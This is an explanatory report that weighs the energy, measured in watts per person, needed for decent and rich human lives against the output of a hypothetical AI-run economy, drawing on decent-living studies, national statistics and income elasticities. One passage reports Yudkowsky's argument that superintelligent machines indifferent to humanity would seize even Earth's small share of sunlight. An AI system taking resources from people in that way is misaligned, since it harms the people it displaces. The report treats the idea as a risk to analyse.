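# How much energy, land and matter a flourishing humanity needs compared with an expanding AI economy

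## The comparison and its units

An AI economy here means production by AI systems and robots that needs little or no human labour and can build more of its own machines. None exists yet, but if one did, the number of workers would no longer limit how much the world can make. Output would still have physical limits, set by energy, land, raw material and how fast machines can copy themselves. People would still need some of the same energy, land and material for food, housing and travel. Much of what people hope and fear about such an economy depends on how much they would use compared with everything else the economy does.

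This comparison is the basis for a hopeful argument that a tiny share of an AI economy's output would keep everyone well, and that whoever controlled the rest would hardly notice the loss. A person can use only so much, because a body needs limited food and warmth and a day has limited hours for travelling. The output of machines that build machines has no such limit, and could grow by many powers of ten before sunlight or matter ran out.

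People who expect AI to bring abundance for all rely on this argument. They use numbers like those Carl Shulman, a researcher on the consequences of advanced AI, gives in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts the argument in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He accepts that the share is tiny but denies that machines indifferent to humanity would leave people even that much.

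Shulman compares humanity's energy use, on the order of 10^13 watts, with the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, which is about 2 × 10^17 watts, or thousands of times more. An economy that captured 5% of that light would have 10^16 watts, or a million watts each for 10 billion people. Shulman adds that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. Whether humanity's current energy use is as negligible as these figures suggest depends on what is counted on each side of the comparison, and the units complicate this more than one might expect.

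### Watts, joules and powers of ten

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy is used, and is measured in watts, with one watt equal to one joule per second. A 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for a quarter of an hour a day averages about 20 watts over the year. Every figure for watts per person below is an average of this kind. These figures cover far more than household use, since they include the energy used to grow food, make goods and run hospitals.

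Statisticians usually publish energy per year instead, in gigajoules (billions of joules) for a person and exajoules (10^18 joules) for the world. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so 1 gigajoule a year is a steady 32 watts, and 1 exajoule a year is 32 gigawatts.

Each step up in the exponent multiplies a quantity by ten, so 10^17 is ten thousand times 10^13, even though the two look similar on the page. A thousand seconds (10^3) is about 17 minutes, a million (10^6) is under 12 days, and a billion (10^9) is nearly 32 years. A terawatt (10^12 watts) is likewise a billion times a kilowatt, which is roughly the draw of a small electric heater.

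### What the world uses now

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives world energy supply in 2025 as 600 exajoules. That is an average of 19.0 terawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts for each of 8.2 billion people. The International Energy Agency's total is higher, at 655 exajoules, or 20.8 terawatts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide*.

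Much of the gap probably comes from firewood, dung and similar fuels. The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables that generate electricity, whereas the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* includes solid bioenergy and waste in demand. The two bodies also report slightly different growth for 2025, at 1.7% and 1.3%. These differences matter little for a comparison across powers of ten, and 20 terawatts, or 2.4 kilowatts a person, is a reasonable round figure.

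Energy use per person varies widely around the average. By the Energy Institute's count, the average American uses 8.6 kilowatts, and the average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 5.0. The average for Africa is 0.45 kilowatts, and for eastern Africa 0.14, though the true figures there must be higher, because the count omits the untraded wood that so many households use for cooking.

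### Primary and final energy

These figures are all for primary energy, which is energy as people take it from nature, before losses in power stations and refineries. Final energy is energy as it reaches the user, such as electricity at the socket or petrol in the tank. The difference is large because fossil fuels made up 86% of primary energy in 2025 and roughly two-thirds of their energy is lost in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*.

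That two-thirds includes losses after delivery as well as the gap between primary and final energy. Petrol in a tank counts as final energy, but the engine loses most of it as heat. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, the think tank Ember notes that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of its petrol equivalent. Energy use can therefore fall a long way while the driver covers the same distance.

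Accounting methods also distort the comparison. Nuclear and solar power each generated just under 9% of the world's electricity in 2025. The Energy Institute counts nuclear power as the heat reactors produce, assuming that a third of it becomes electricity, so nuclear adds 31 exajoules to the world energy total. It counts solar power as the electricity itself, which adds about 10 exajoules for nearly the same output. If solar panels replaced every reactor and generated the same amount of electricity, the world total would fall by about 20 exajoules even though electricity use had not changed. The Energy Institute adopted this method only in 2025. Before that, it counted renewables as the fossil fuel that would have produced the same electricity, so older and newer editions may use different methods.

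Dividing final energy by primary energy understates how much of the world's energy people need, because it leaves out the losses before delivery. If a life needs 500 watts of final energy, ten billion such lives need 5 terawatts, which is a quarter of the 20 terawatts of primary energy that the world now uses. But if all of that final energy were electricity from thermal power stations that lose two-thirds of the fuel's energy as heat, supplying it would take 15 terawatts of fuel, or three-quarters of the world's primary energy use. The share for today's mix of fuels lies somewhere between, since much less energy is lost in delivering fuel to a gas boiler or a car.

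Statistics on data centres, the nearest measurable thing to an AI economy today, usually count only electricity, so they can also mislead when compared with total energy use. Electricity made up 23% of the world's final energy in 2025, according to the IEA figures in Down To Earth's *COP31*, a report on this year's climate talks. Machines that used a tenth of the world's electricity would therefore use only about 2.3% of its final energy.

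In an economy that ran on solar panels, these differences would mostly disappear, because solar electricity counts one for one and loses only a little on the grid. There would be a new gap between the sunlight that falls on a panel and the electricity that leaves it, which Shulman's 5% or 10% accounts for. Below, the power an economy commands means the power it has after capture, not all the light that shines nearby.

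### The human share

The comparison comes down to one fraction. Write N for the number of people, p for the power each of them uses, and P for all the power the economy commands, including the part that goes to people. Then

human share = (N × p) / P

The same fraction applies to land in hectares and material in tonnes. Each needs a separate calculation because an economy with energy to spare may still be short of farmland or copper. A share above 100% means the economy cannot provide that way of life for everyone.

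N stays at 10 billion people throughout, all with the bodies people have now. This is a generous allowance compared with today's 8.2 billion, but it is also a strong assumption, and the hopeful argument depends heavily on it. The share shrinks only because P grows while N × p stays constant. It would never fall if either the population or each person's use grew as fast as the economy while the other stayed constant.

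This report uses three budgets per person for p. The basic budget is 500 watts, rounded up from 485 watts, which Frierson's textbook chapter *How Much Power Do We Need?* (2026) gives as the minimum for a decent life with efficient equipment. The rich-world budget is 10 kilowatts, somewhat above the American average and twice the OECD average. The lavish budget is 1 megawatt, Shulman's figure.

| Budget | Power per person | Total for 10 billion people | Multiple of world use in 2025 | Economy in which the total is one-thousandth |
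|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 watts | 5 terawatts | 0.25 | 5,000 terawatts |
| Rich-world | 10 kilowatts | 100 terawatts | 5 | 100,000 terawatts |
| Lavish | 1 megawatt | 10,000 terawatts | 500 | 10,000,000 terawatts |

The basic budget measures final energy, while the rich-world budget resembles national statistics for primary energy, which include the waste heat of engines and power stations. An electrified version of the same comfortable life would need less energy, perhaps half or even a third as much, so the step from basic to rich-world is probably smaller than the apparent factor of twenty. A factor of two or three matters a good deal in a comparison with today's economy, but little when the budgets span a factor of 2,000 and the economies under discussion span far more.

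The last column suggests that the strength of the hopeful argument depends on the budget. A tiny share here means one part in a thousand. For the basic budget to be tiny, the economy must use 5,000 terawatts, which is 250 times present use but only a few percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For the rich-world budget, it must use 100,000 terawatts, or half of that sunlight. For the lavish budget, it must use fifty times all the sunlight the Earth receives, which would be possible only in space.

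Shulman's example is an economy of 10,000 terawatts, roughly the power available from capturing 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The basic budget would take 0.05% of that power, the rich-world budget 1%, and the lavish budget of a megawatt per person all of it. The lavish budget takes the whole supply because he calculated it by dividing that supply among the people. The same Earth-bound economy therefore cannot both give everyone a megawatt and use only a tiny share of its power on people.

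### Need, want and gift

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up three questions that have different kinds of answers: how little people need, how much they would want if they could have it, and whether those who control the economy would let them have it.

Need is the easiest of these to estimate. One can list what a decent life requires, work out the energy each item takes, and add up the results. People will disagree about the list and the efficiency of the equipment, but those disagreements change the total only by a factor of two or five.

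What people want is harder to estimate than what they need, because nobody has yet lived in a world where machines do all the work for almost nothing. Shulman imagines a robot nanny for every child, on duty day and night. No list of decent living standards includes one, but many parents might want one. People who make the hopeful argument tend to base the numerator on what people need ("a few hundred watts would do") and their picture of the good life on what people want, which makes a splendid life seem to require little energy.

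Yudkowsky doubts that machines would leave us sunlight just because they could easily spare it. He calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so a civilisation of machines that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for us. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, for $77 out of $170 billion. Arnault could pay without noticing, but that is no reason to think he would. Yudkowsky doesn't expect trade to secure our share either. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but this doesn't mean that people could make more from their patch of sunlight than machines could. If they couldn't, the machines would do better to take it.

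The objection works against arguments from size alone, which MIRI attributes to effective accelerationists, people who want AI development to go faster. It does not change how small the share is. Yudkowsky puts the share even lower, noting that 800 gigawatts would keep every living human body running, at 100 watts each. He argues that Earth's own sunlight would be ample if the machines cared about people, but that even the whole solar system would not help if they didn't.

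That seems right at the two extremes, but many cases fall between them. If whoever controls the economy cares about people only slightly, or faces only mild pressure from voters or owners to provide for them, it matters very much whether doing so takes one part in a billion of the economy's resources or one part in ten, because a weak motive can be enough when the share is small. The physical share therefore affects whether people will be provided for, but cannot settle it, so the comparison here is mainly about need and want.

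## How much energy a good life takes

Researchers have estimated people's energy needs in two ways. One is to add up the energy it takes to provide the goods and services that a decent life requires. This gives around 500 watts a person, which is the source of the basic budget. The other is to compare countries and find the level of energy use beyond which people stop living longer or becoming happier. This gives as much as 4,800 watts a person, if the energy that went into imported goods is counted towards the country that buys them. Less than half of that gap arises because the first method measures final energy and the second measures primary energy.

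### Lists of what people need

José Goldemberg and colleagues made an early estimate in *Basic needs and much more with one kilowatt per capita* (1985). They added up the energy for household cooking and food storage, floor space for businesses, passenger and freight transport, farming, and making materials such as steel and cement. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) puts their total at about 30 gigajoules of final energy per person a year, or just under a kilowatt. In *Energy requirements for decent living in India, Brazil and South Africa* (2019), Rao, Min and Mastrucci object that Goldemberg's group assumed the energy needed to manufacture products instead of calculating it, and had no comprehensive account of what people need.

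Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min had tried to give that account in 2018 with a list they called decent living standards. An item belongs on the list if it meets at least one basic need, does not stop others from meeting theirs, and is either the only way to meet that need or the way people around the world overwhelmingly prefer. The last condition probably explains why fridges and phones are on the list, since people have lived without them but few would now choose to. The list also covers food, housing with enough space and a comfortable temperature, light, hot and running water, waste collection, clothes and a way to wash them, hospitals, schools, computers and about 7,000 kilometres of travel a year. Rao and Min think people need these things to live well, but do not claim that having them is enough.

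The same list takes very different amounts of energy in different countries. Rao and colleagues calculate that once all the buildings and equipment exist, running them would take 10 to 11 gigajoules per person a year in India, 14 to 16 in South Africa and 19 to 21 in Brazil. Construction adds between 1.4 and 3.2 gigajoules. Travel accounts for most of the difference between countries. In India, more than two-thirds of people who use motorised transport go by bus or train. Brazilians depend on roads and private vehicles, so their travel alone would take about as much energy as everything on the list in India. The standards are deliberately low. For example, the allowance for air conditioning cools only the bedrooms, only at night, and only to 26 degrees.

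### The 500-watt life

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues wanted to know how low the figure could go if everyone in the world had the things on Rao and Min's list and the most efficient equipment available. For each service they multiplied an amount by the energy that one unit of it takes, then added up the results:

energy per person = sum over all services of (amount of the service × energy per unit)

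The energy per unit includes making things as well as running them, so the figure for a fridge covers the energy used to make its steel and assemble it in the factory, as well as the electricity it runs on.

They set the amounts at what they considered just enough. Four people share a home of 60 square metres, one cooker, one fridge-freezer, one washing machine and one laptop. Everyone over ten has a phone. Each person gets 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories of food and 50 litres of water a day. They also get 4 kilograms of new clothes and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, with the distance depending on how densely populated the country is. There are eight hospital beds for every thousand people, more than Scandinavian countries tend to have.

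For example, each person has 20 litres of hot water a day, 15 for a short shower and 5 for other washing. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4,184 joules. Heating 20 litres from 10 degrees, roughly the average temperature in Britain, to 50 degrees in a 95% efficient boiler therefore takes 20 × 4,184 × 40 / 0.95, or about 3.5 million joules. Spread over the 86,400 seconds of a day, that is 41 watts. Lighting a third of the home for six hours a day with the best LEDs takes only about 1 watt per person.

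The scenario's assumptions about technology are more ambitious than its assumptions about the amounts people consume. It assumes that highly insulated new buildings replace every home, school, shop and hospital in the world. Cars weigh a tonne including passengers, carry three people on average, and use about 70% less energy per passenger-kilometre than today's. All land transport runs on electricity. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues consider this technically achievable, but they do not claim that everyone could afford it.

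The supplement to *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* breaks the results down by country and service. Converted into watts, the budget of one person in the United Kingdom looks like this:

| Service | What it includes | Watts |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Growing, processing, cooking and cold storage | 101 |
| Home | Construction, heating, cooling and light | 48 |
| Hygiene | Water supply, hot water and waste collection | 54 |
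| Clothing | Making and washing clothes | 19 |
| Health care | Hospitals, other care and medicines | 44 |
| Education | Building and running schools | 13 |
| Communication | Phones, laptops, networks and data centres | 16 |
| Travel | Vehicles, their energy, roads and railways | 82 |
| Other | Shops, freight and building the power supply | 105 |
| Total | | 482 |

Heating and electricity at home would account for only a small part of this energy. Running homes, schools, hospitals and land vehicles takes 4 to 7 gigajoules a year, depending on the country, which is less than half the total. The rest goes mostly into growing food, making and delivering goods, and building things.

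Millward-Hopkins and colleagues modelled 119 countries and found that the total ranges from 13 gigajoules a year in places with mild weather and short journeys to 18.4 in Kyrgyzstan, which has cold winters and a scattered population. The average is 15.3 gigajoules a year, or 485 watts. Frierson's textbook chapter gives the same figure, but the figure presumably comes from this estimate, so it adds no independent support for the basic budget.

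The world would need 149 exajoules a year in 2050, more than 60% below final energy use at the time of the study, even though the population would be larger. About 100 of the 119 countries studied already use more than their people would need, and the heaviest users could in principle cut their use by about 95%.

### The same list with today's equipment

In *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021) made a similar calculation using the technology countries have now. They assumed that no product would become more efficient, because they knew of no reliable way to forecast efficiency gains for each product and region. Their total for 2050 is 156 exajoules a year, or about 17 gigajoules per person, which is an average of 540 watts.

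This is surprisingly close to 149 exajoules, given that one estimate assumes near-ideal equipment and the other today's. The estimates are close partly because Kikstra and colleagues assume a population of 9.2 billion, rather than nearly 10 billion, and allow less travel. They set the standard at 23.4 kilometres a day, the average for motorised travel within the daily living area in Japan, and assume that car-dependent regions shift towards Japan's use of public transport.

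But the two totals are closer than the estimates for individual uses. Running vehicles takes 65 of Kikstra's 156 exajoules, or about 7 gigajoules a person. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allow only about 3 gigajoules a person for travel, even though their figure also covers building the vehicles, roads and railways. They allow more than Kikstra does for food, schools and communications.

The regional figures differ even more. In the near-ideal world, an American needs 16 gigajoules a year and an Indian 15, because they have the same buildings and cars and differ only in climate, distances and the age of the population. Kikstra and colleagues let diets, cities and transport systems vary as they do now, and get 36 gigajoules for North America and 9 for South Asia. Their low global average therefore depends on billions of people continuing to eat little meat and travel by bus. If everyone needed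 as much as North Americans do with today's equipment, the average would be about 1,100 watts, more than twice the basic budget.

Together, the two studies make it likely that a decent life for everyone would take less energy than the world already uses, though they do not show that 500 watts per person would be enough for everyone everywhere. Kikstra and colleagues estimate that building all the missing homes, railways, water systems and so on by 2040 would take 290 exajoules in total, less than three-quarters of the world's final energy use in a single year.

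The world's final energy use is about two and a half times the 156 exajoules that would support decent living for everyone, yet only 88 exajoules went to that purpose in 2015. In sub-Saharan Africa, over 60% of people on average fell short on more than half of the indicators of decent living. High total energy use has not so far been enough to meet everyone's needs, which is reason to doubt that a large AI economy would meet them automatically.

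### What happens as countries use more energy

A list of goods reflects what people need only if its compilers chose well. National statistics provide a partial check because they show how people fare at different levels of energy use.

*Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), by the Stanford University Earth scientist Rob Jackson and his colleagues, compares energy use in 140 countries between 1971 and 2018 with nine measures of how well people live. The measures include life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply, sanitation, access to electricity and air quality. For each one, the researchers looked for the level of energy use above which more energy brings little further improvement, after separating the energy that improves people's lives from energy that countries waste or use for other purposes, such as trade.

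Most measures of well-being improve steeply with energy use at first, then level off somewhere between 10 and 75 gigajoules of primary energy per person a year, according to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health*. The top of that range, about 2,400 watts, is slightly below the 2018 world average of 79 gigajoules. Jackson and colleagues conclude that if everyone had that average, people everywhere could in principle come close to the best health and happiness that any country now achieves. The exception is air quality, which keeps improving up to 125 gigajoules, probably because countries have tended to burn dirty fuels first and clean up after they became rich, rather than because clean air takes so much energy.

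These figures are for primary energy, so the gap between them and the 500-watt budget, which counts final energy, looks larger than it is. When Millward-Hopkins and colleagues wrote, the world's final energy use was roughly two-thirds of its primary energy use. At that ratio, 79 gigajoules of primary energy would provide a little over 50 gigajoules of final energy, or about 1,700 watts, which is still more than three times the 500-watt budget.

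A flattening curve also has no obvious end. Vogel, Steinberger and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-economic conditions for satisfying human needs at low energy use*, fitted curves of this kind to data from 106 countries, mostly for 2012. For each human need, they assumed a ceiling that countries approach as they use more energy. Leaving aside some rescaling, the equation is

log(ceiling − achievement) = a + b × log(energy per person)

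where b is negative if people fare better in countries that use more energy. Every doubling of energy use then closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. Suppose that each doubling halves the gap, and that a country using 10 gigajoules per person is 16 years short of the highest possible life expectancy. It would be 8 years short at 20 gigajoules, 4 at 40, 2 at 80 and 1 at 160. The first 10 extra gigajoules gain eight years and the last 80 gain one. The curve never becomes completely flat, so the point at which people have enough energy depends on how small a gain one is prepared to ignore.

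Vogel and colleagues set a target for each need. For example, healthy life expectancy had to reach 65 years, and 95% of the population had to have enough food. The same 95% target applied to improved water sources and to improved sanitation. They compared each country's energy use with a limit of 27 gigajoules of final energy per person a year, or about 860 watts, which they considered the most the world could use while limiting warming to 1.5 degrees without removing carbon dioxide from the air. No country met all the targets within that limit.

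### Why equal energy buys unequal lives

Countries that use the same amount of energy can have very different levels of well-being. Jackson and colleagues found at least ten that do better than most others with similar energy use, including Albania, Bangladesh, Cuba, Denmark, Norway and Sri Lanka, which otherwise have little in common.

Vogel and colleagues tried to explain such differences by estimating how 12 characteristics of a country's politics, economy, geography and infrastructure change the relationship between energy use and how well people's needs are met. Good public services, more equal incomes, democracy and wide access to electricity are each associated with people faring better and needing less energy to do so. Dependence on extracting natural resources and economic growth in countries that are already moderately affluent are each associated with the opposite.

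Public services plausibly save energy, since a clinic or a bus serves many people who would otherwise each need something of their own, or go without. But these are correlations, and some may partly reflect how countries account for energy. Vogel and colleagues used figures for energy use within each country's borders. A mining country's total therefore includes the energy used to produce metal for export, which would make the country look inefficient at meeting its own people's needs even if it were not.

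The same accounting makes countries that import a lot appear to use less energy than they do. If a Dane buys a washing machine made in China, the statistics count the energy used to make it as China's. Jackson and colleagues' energy supply figures have this problem and also omit fuel for international flights and shipping. Studies that assign energy to the final consumer find that people in countries with good social outcomes use more than the usual statistics suggest. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite an estimate that, counted this way, the benefits level off above 100 to 150 gigajoules of primary energy per person a year, or 3,200 to 4,800 watts. That is up to twice the level at which Jackson's measures flatten.

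Comparisons between countries can also overestimate how much energy people need. Rao and colleagues note that these comparisons often don't account for income or climate, so they may count energy that people use only because they are rich as energy they need. The estimates also include the effects of current waste and inequality. If a country lights empty offices and burns fuel in traffic jams, that energy is counted as part of what its citizens need to live long lives. A country that avoided such waste might do as well with much less.

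### Whether the minimum is too low

Lists tend to underestimate the energy a good life takes. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that it is easier to forget something essential than to count it twice, and easier to leave out part of a supply chain than to include too much of it. Their estimate for a British citizen, for instance, includes no energy for making tea. Hot drinks are not on Rao and Min's list, and a litre of them a day would add about 10% to the energy for hot water. That is only 4 watts, but many small omissions could add up.

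A more common complaint is that living on so little energy would mean going back to caves. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues reply that people would have fridges, washing machines, hot showers, computers and homes kept at about 20 degrees all year, with hospitals and schools nearby. This shows that 500 watts doesn't mean squalor, but it is less convincing to people who want modern prosperity rather than a decent minimum. A family of four in 60 square metres with a single laptop has what it needs, but few families in rich countries would choose to live that way.

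National statistics only partly support the claim that the minimum energy needed for a good life is low. They suggest that people in countries using far more energy than average are hardly any healthier or happier for it. But several of the measures had to level off, because no more than 100% of a population can have electricity or sanitation, so the levelling off doesn't mean that people have everything they would like.

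A fair amount of extra comfort takes surprisingly little energy. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues ran a more generous version of their model, with three people in each home instead of four, 80% more floor space and twice as much water per person, and more meat, food waste, flying and private cars. This raised the total from about 15 gigajoules per person a year to 24, a continuous 760 watts.

Technology matters slightly more. Less advanced buildings, vehicles and factories raised the total to 26 gigajoules, even with consumption kept at the original modest amounts. The two changes multiply, since a larger home loses more heat when its walls are worse. Together they bring the total to about 40 gigajoules, or nearly 1,300 watts. Even this version assumes equipment and habits that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues call ambitious.

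Their sensitivity tests give a similar result. If every tested input moved halfway from its default to its high value, the world would use just under 300 exajoules in 2050, or close to one kilowatt per person. Despite its rough methods, the 1985 estimate may therefore have been about right for a decent life with good but not perfect equipment. The basic budget of 500 watts looks like a minimum that people could reach only if nearly everything went well.

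An AI economy might make a 500-watt world easier to reach. The hardest part is replacing nearly every building and vehicle on Earth, and cheap robot labour would remove much of the cost. However, if energy were abundant, people would also have less reason to replace them, because saving a kilowatt per person would make little difference.

### From a decent life to a rich one

The only evidence for the rich-world budget of 10 kilowatts is that people in some countries use about that much. The average American used 284 gigajoules of primary energy a year in Jackson's data, or 9 kilowatts. The rich-world budget has no supporting list of goods like Rao and Min's list for the basic budget.

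The models account for only a small part of the rich-world energy budget. The most generous version of the decent life takes nearly 1,300 watts of final energy, or about 1,900 watts of primary energy at today's world average for losses in power stations and refineries. The remaining 8 kilowatts or so must go on larger homes, longer journeys, more goods and less efficient equipment than this version allows, and on whatever the list left out. Stanford attributes high American energy use partly to transport. The contribution of each of the other items is less clear, but extra income raises demand for some things more than others. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues note that someone whose income rose fivefold might well move to a house five times larger, but would be unlikely to eat 12,500 kilocalories a day.

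The rich-world budget is therefore an estimate of what many people would want, and a generous one, given how much of it is waste heat. As an estimate of need it would be far too high. The main estimates compare as follows, with the last column extending each of them to 10 billion people:

| Estimate | Type of energy | Watts per person | Terawatts for 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living, near-ideal equipment (Millward-Hopkins and colleagues) | Final | 485 | 5 |
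| Decent living, today's equipment and regional habits (Kikstra and colleagues) | Final | 540 | 5 |
| One-kilowatt estimate of 1985 | Final | 950 | 10 |
| More comfort, less advanced equipment (Millward-Hopkins and colleagues) | Final | 1,270 | 13 |
| Highest level at which most of Jackson's measures flatten | Primary | 2,400 | 24 |
| Level at which benefits flatten when imports count | Primary | 3,200–4,800 | 32–48 |
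| Average American in Jackson's data | Primary | 9,000 | 90 |

The evidence suggests that a decent life takes about 500 to 1,300 watts of final energy. For a life as long, healthy and happy as any country now provides, a reasonable upper estimate is 5 kilowatts of primary energy, which future technology would probably reduce. Ten billion people would therefore use between 5 and 50 terawatts, or between a quarter and two and a half times the world's present energy use. That is 0.05% to 0.5% of the 10,000 terawatts in Shulman's economy.

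## Whether energy use levels off as people get richer

People in an AI economy might be far richer than Americans are today, and the human share would shrink only if people's demand for energy grew more slowly than the economy. The hopeful argument therefore depends on saturation, meaning that a person's energy use levels off as their income keeps rising.

### Decades of flat or falling use

Americans use less energy per person than they did in the late 1970s. Primary energy use in 1950 was 7.6 kilowatts per person, or 227 million British thermal units (Btu) a year, according to the *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). BloombergQuint's *Hey, Energy, We’re Kind Of Over You* dates the peak to 1978–79 and estimates that use in 2020 was 22% lower, which implies a peak of about 12 kilowatts. Use in 2023 was 9.3 kilowatts, or 279 million Btu a year,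 according to EIA's *How much energy does a person use in a year?*. Revised accounting explains a little of the fall.

Between 1980 and 2017, US output per person rose by 85% after inflation, while energy use per person fell by an eighth. Stanford University attributes the decline since the late 1970s largely to better efficiency.

Britain's fall is steeper. *UK Energy in Brief 2026* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026) puts primary energy use at 213.6 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1990, 234.8 million in 2000 and 162.5 million in 2025. With populations of roughly 57, 59 and 69.5 million, that is 5.0, 5.3 and 3.1 kilowatts per person. The economy grew by 86% between 1990 and 2025.

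More than half of the British fall since 2000 happened before the energy reached its users. Power stations, refineries and grids now lose or consume about 40 million tonnes less a year, partly because wind and solar have replaced some fossil fuels. Final energy is a better guide to what people want, and it fell less steeply. DESNZ's figures, converted to watts per person, are:

| Final energy use | 2000 | 2025 |
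|---|---|---|
| Industry | 790 | 330 |
| Homes | 1,050 | 650 |
| Transport | 1,250 | 1,050 |
| Services and farming | 490 | 410 |
| Total | 3,580 | 2,440 |

The UK government's *Energy Consumption in the UK* (2025) attributes the fall in household energy use partly to insulation and better boilers, lights and appliances, with warm weather and high prices also contributing somewhat in recent years. None of these causes shows that people have all the energy they want. A decline caused by efficiency may stop when the easy improvements run out, and one caused by high prices could reverse if an AI economy made energy cheap.

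### Energy in imported goods

Industry accounts for 460 watts of the 1,140-watt fall in the British total. DESNZ's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 1* (2026) attributes the drop in industrial energy use to better efficiency and a shift from traditional manufacturing to higher-value processes such as pharmaceuticals. That shift may mean that factories moved abroad and Britain now imports what they used to make.

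But even if all 460 watts had moved abroad, 60% of the fall would remain. That part happened in homes, transport and services, where imports matter much less. The true share could be lower than 60%, because people may have bought more foreign goods than were needed to replace what British industry stopped making.

In the United States, the energy used to make imports would have to be 2.7 kilowatts per person higher than in the late 1970s to cancel the whole decline since the peak. The American Geosciences Institute's *How much energy does a person use in a year?* puts industry's share of the country's energy use in 2017 at 32%, which is about 3.2 kilowatts per person. The increase would therefore have to be nearly as much energy as all of American industry uses. Trade may well explain some of the decline, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

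Energy footprints are a more direct test because they include the energy used to make imports. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* (Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag, 2025) covers 119 countries but has footprints only for 2011, so it assumes that each country's ratio of footprint to domestic energy use stayed the same from 1990 to 2015. Its estimates therefore cannot show whether imports grew.

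They checked the assumption against Eora, a database of trade between the world's industries, and report that energy footprints and domestic energy use track each other over time. If so, counting imports raises the level of energy use in rich countries more than it changes the trend. Most of the levelling off probably remains when imports are counted, though part of the decline may not.

### Why the plateau may not be a ceiling

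Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also provide evidence against energy use leveling off. For each country, they estimated how much energy people would have to use on average for the poorest tenth to have a decent life, given how unequally that country distributes energy. About half of the countries used more than this, and around two in three of those increased their energy use per person between 1990 and 2015.

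This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the threshold is only 32 to 69 gigajoules of final energy a year, or about 1.0 to 2.2 kilowatts. Many countries above it are not rich, so their energy use could still level off at higher incomes. But the countries with the largest surpluses were as likely to be increasing their use as those with the largest shortfalls, which would be unexpected if demand had generally reached its limit.

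Rich countries also differ widely in how much energy they use per person. According to the American Geosciences Institute, primary energy use in 2015 was about 13.4 kilowatts per person in Canada, 7.5 in South Korea, 4.9 in Japan and 4.1 in the United Kingdom. If energy use levelled off because people had enough, these countries should use more similar amounts, even after allowing for Canada's winters and distances. The level at which each country's energy use flattens seems to depend on its housing, transport, industry and prices.

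Some places are far above any of these levels. The UN Statistics Division's *2025 Energy Statistics Pocketbook* (2025) lists energy supply per person in 2022 as 969 gigajoules in Iceland and 638 in Qatar, or 31 and 20 kilowatts. Much of this energy goes to export industries, such as aluminium in Iceland and gas in Qatar, and Iceland's geothermal power stations waste a lot of heat. These totals are therefore a poor guide to what a household would use, but they suggest that cheap energy attracts industries that can use it.

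Total energy use in the United States is also rising again. It grew by 2% in 2025, according to EIA's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026), though it remained below the 2007 record. Data centres, cryptocurrency and electric cars account for part of the recent increase.

### How energy use responds to income

Economists describe the relationship between energy and income with an income elasticity, the percentage rise in energy use that accompanies a 1% rise in income. If the elasticity is constant, then

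new energy use / old energy use = (new income / old income)^elasticity

With an elasticity of 1, energy use doubles whenever income doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by 41%. With an elasticity of 0, which would be perfect saturation, it stays the same.

Comparisons across many countries usually give an income elasticity of energy use somewhat below 1, so richer countries use more energy but less for each dollar of income. A single comparison can be misleading. Iceland's income per person is about 3.3 times the world average and its energy use per person is 12.5 times the average, which would imply an elasticity above 2, but geology explains much of its high energy use.

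Following one country over time avoids some of these problems. EIA's 2018 tables give energy per person and energy per dollar of output. Dividing the first by the second gives output per person, a reasonable measure of income. The elasticity changes greatly from one period to the next. The last column applies each period's elasticity to an income a thousand times higher, starting from the 2023 level of 9.3 kilowatts per person.

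| Period | Energy per person | Income per person | Income elasticity | American use at 1,000 times the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | +46% | +61% | 0.79 | About 2 megawatts |
| 1970–2000 | +6% | +93% | 0.08 | About 17 kilowatts |
| 2000–2017 | −14% | +18% | −0.91 | About 17 watts |

The final figure is absurd, since it is less energy than a human body needs to keep running. The others are no more reliable as forecasts, because these elasticities mix the effect of income with other changes, including the oil shocks of the 1970s, better technology and the movement of factories abroad. An economist in 1970 could have extrapolated from the previous twenty years and predicted energy use of more than twice the lavish budget, while one in 2000 could have extrapolated from the previous thirty and predicted less than twice what Americans already used.

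### Electricity at a tenth of the price

Energy might also be much cheaper in an AI economy. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use that follows a 1% rise in price, and it is normally negative because people buy less when prices rise. Long-run estimates matter most here because people take years to replace heaters, cars and factories.

Published long-run estimates of the price elasticity of household electricity use range from −0.29 to −0.39 among customers of local utilities in the United States, and from −0.53 to −0.56 in the European Union. European industry responds more strongly to price, at −0.75 to −1.01. If an elasticity stays constant, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies use by 10 raised to the elasticity's absolute value. Households would use about twice as much electricity at −0.29 and about 3.6 times as much at −0.56. European industry would use between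 5.6 and 10 times as much.

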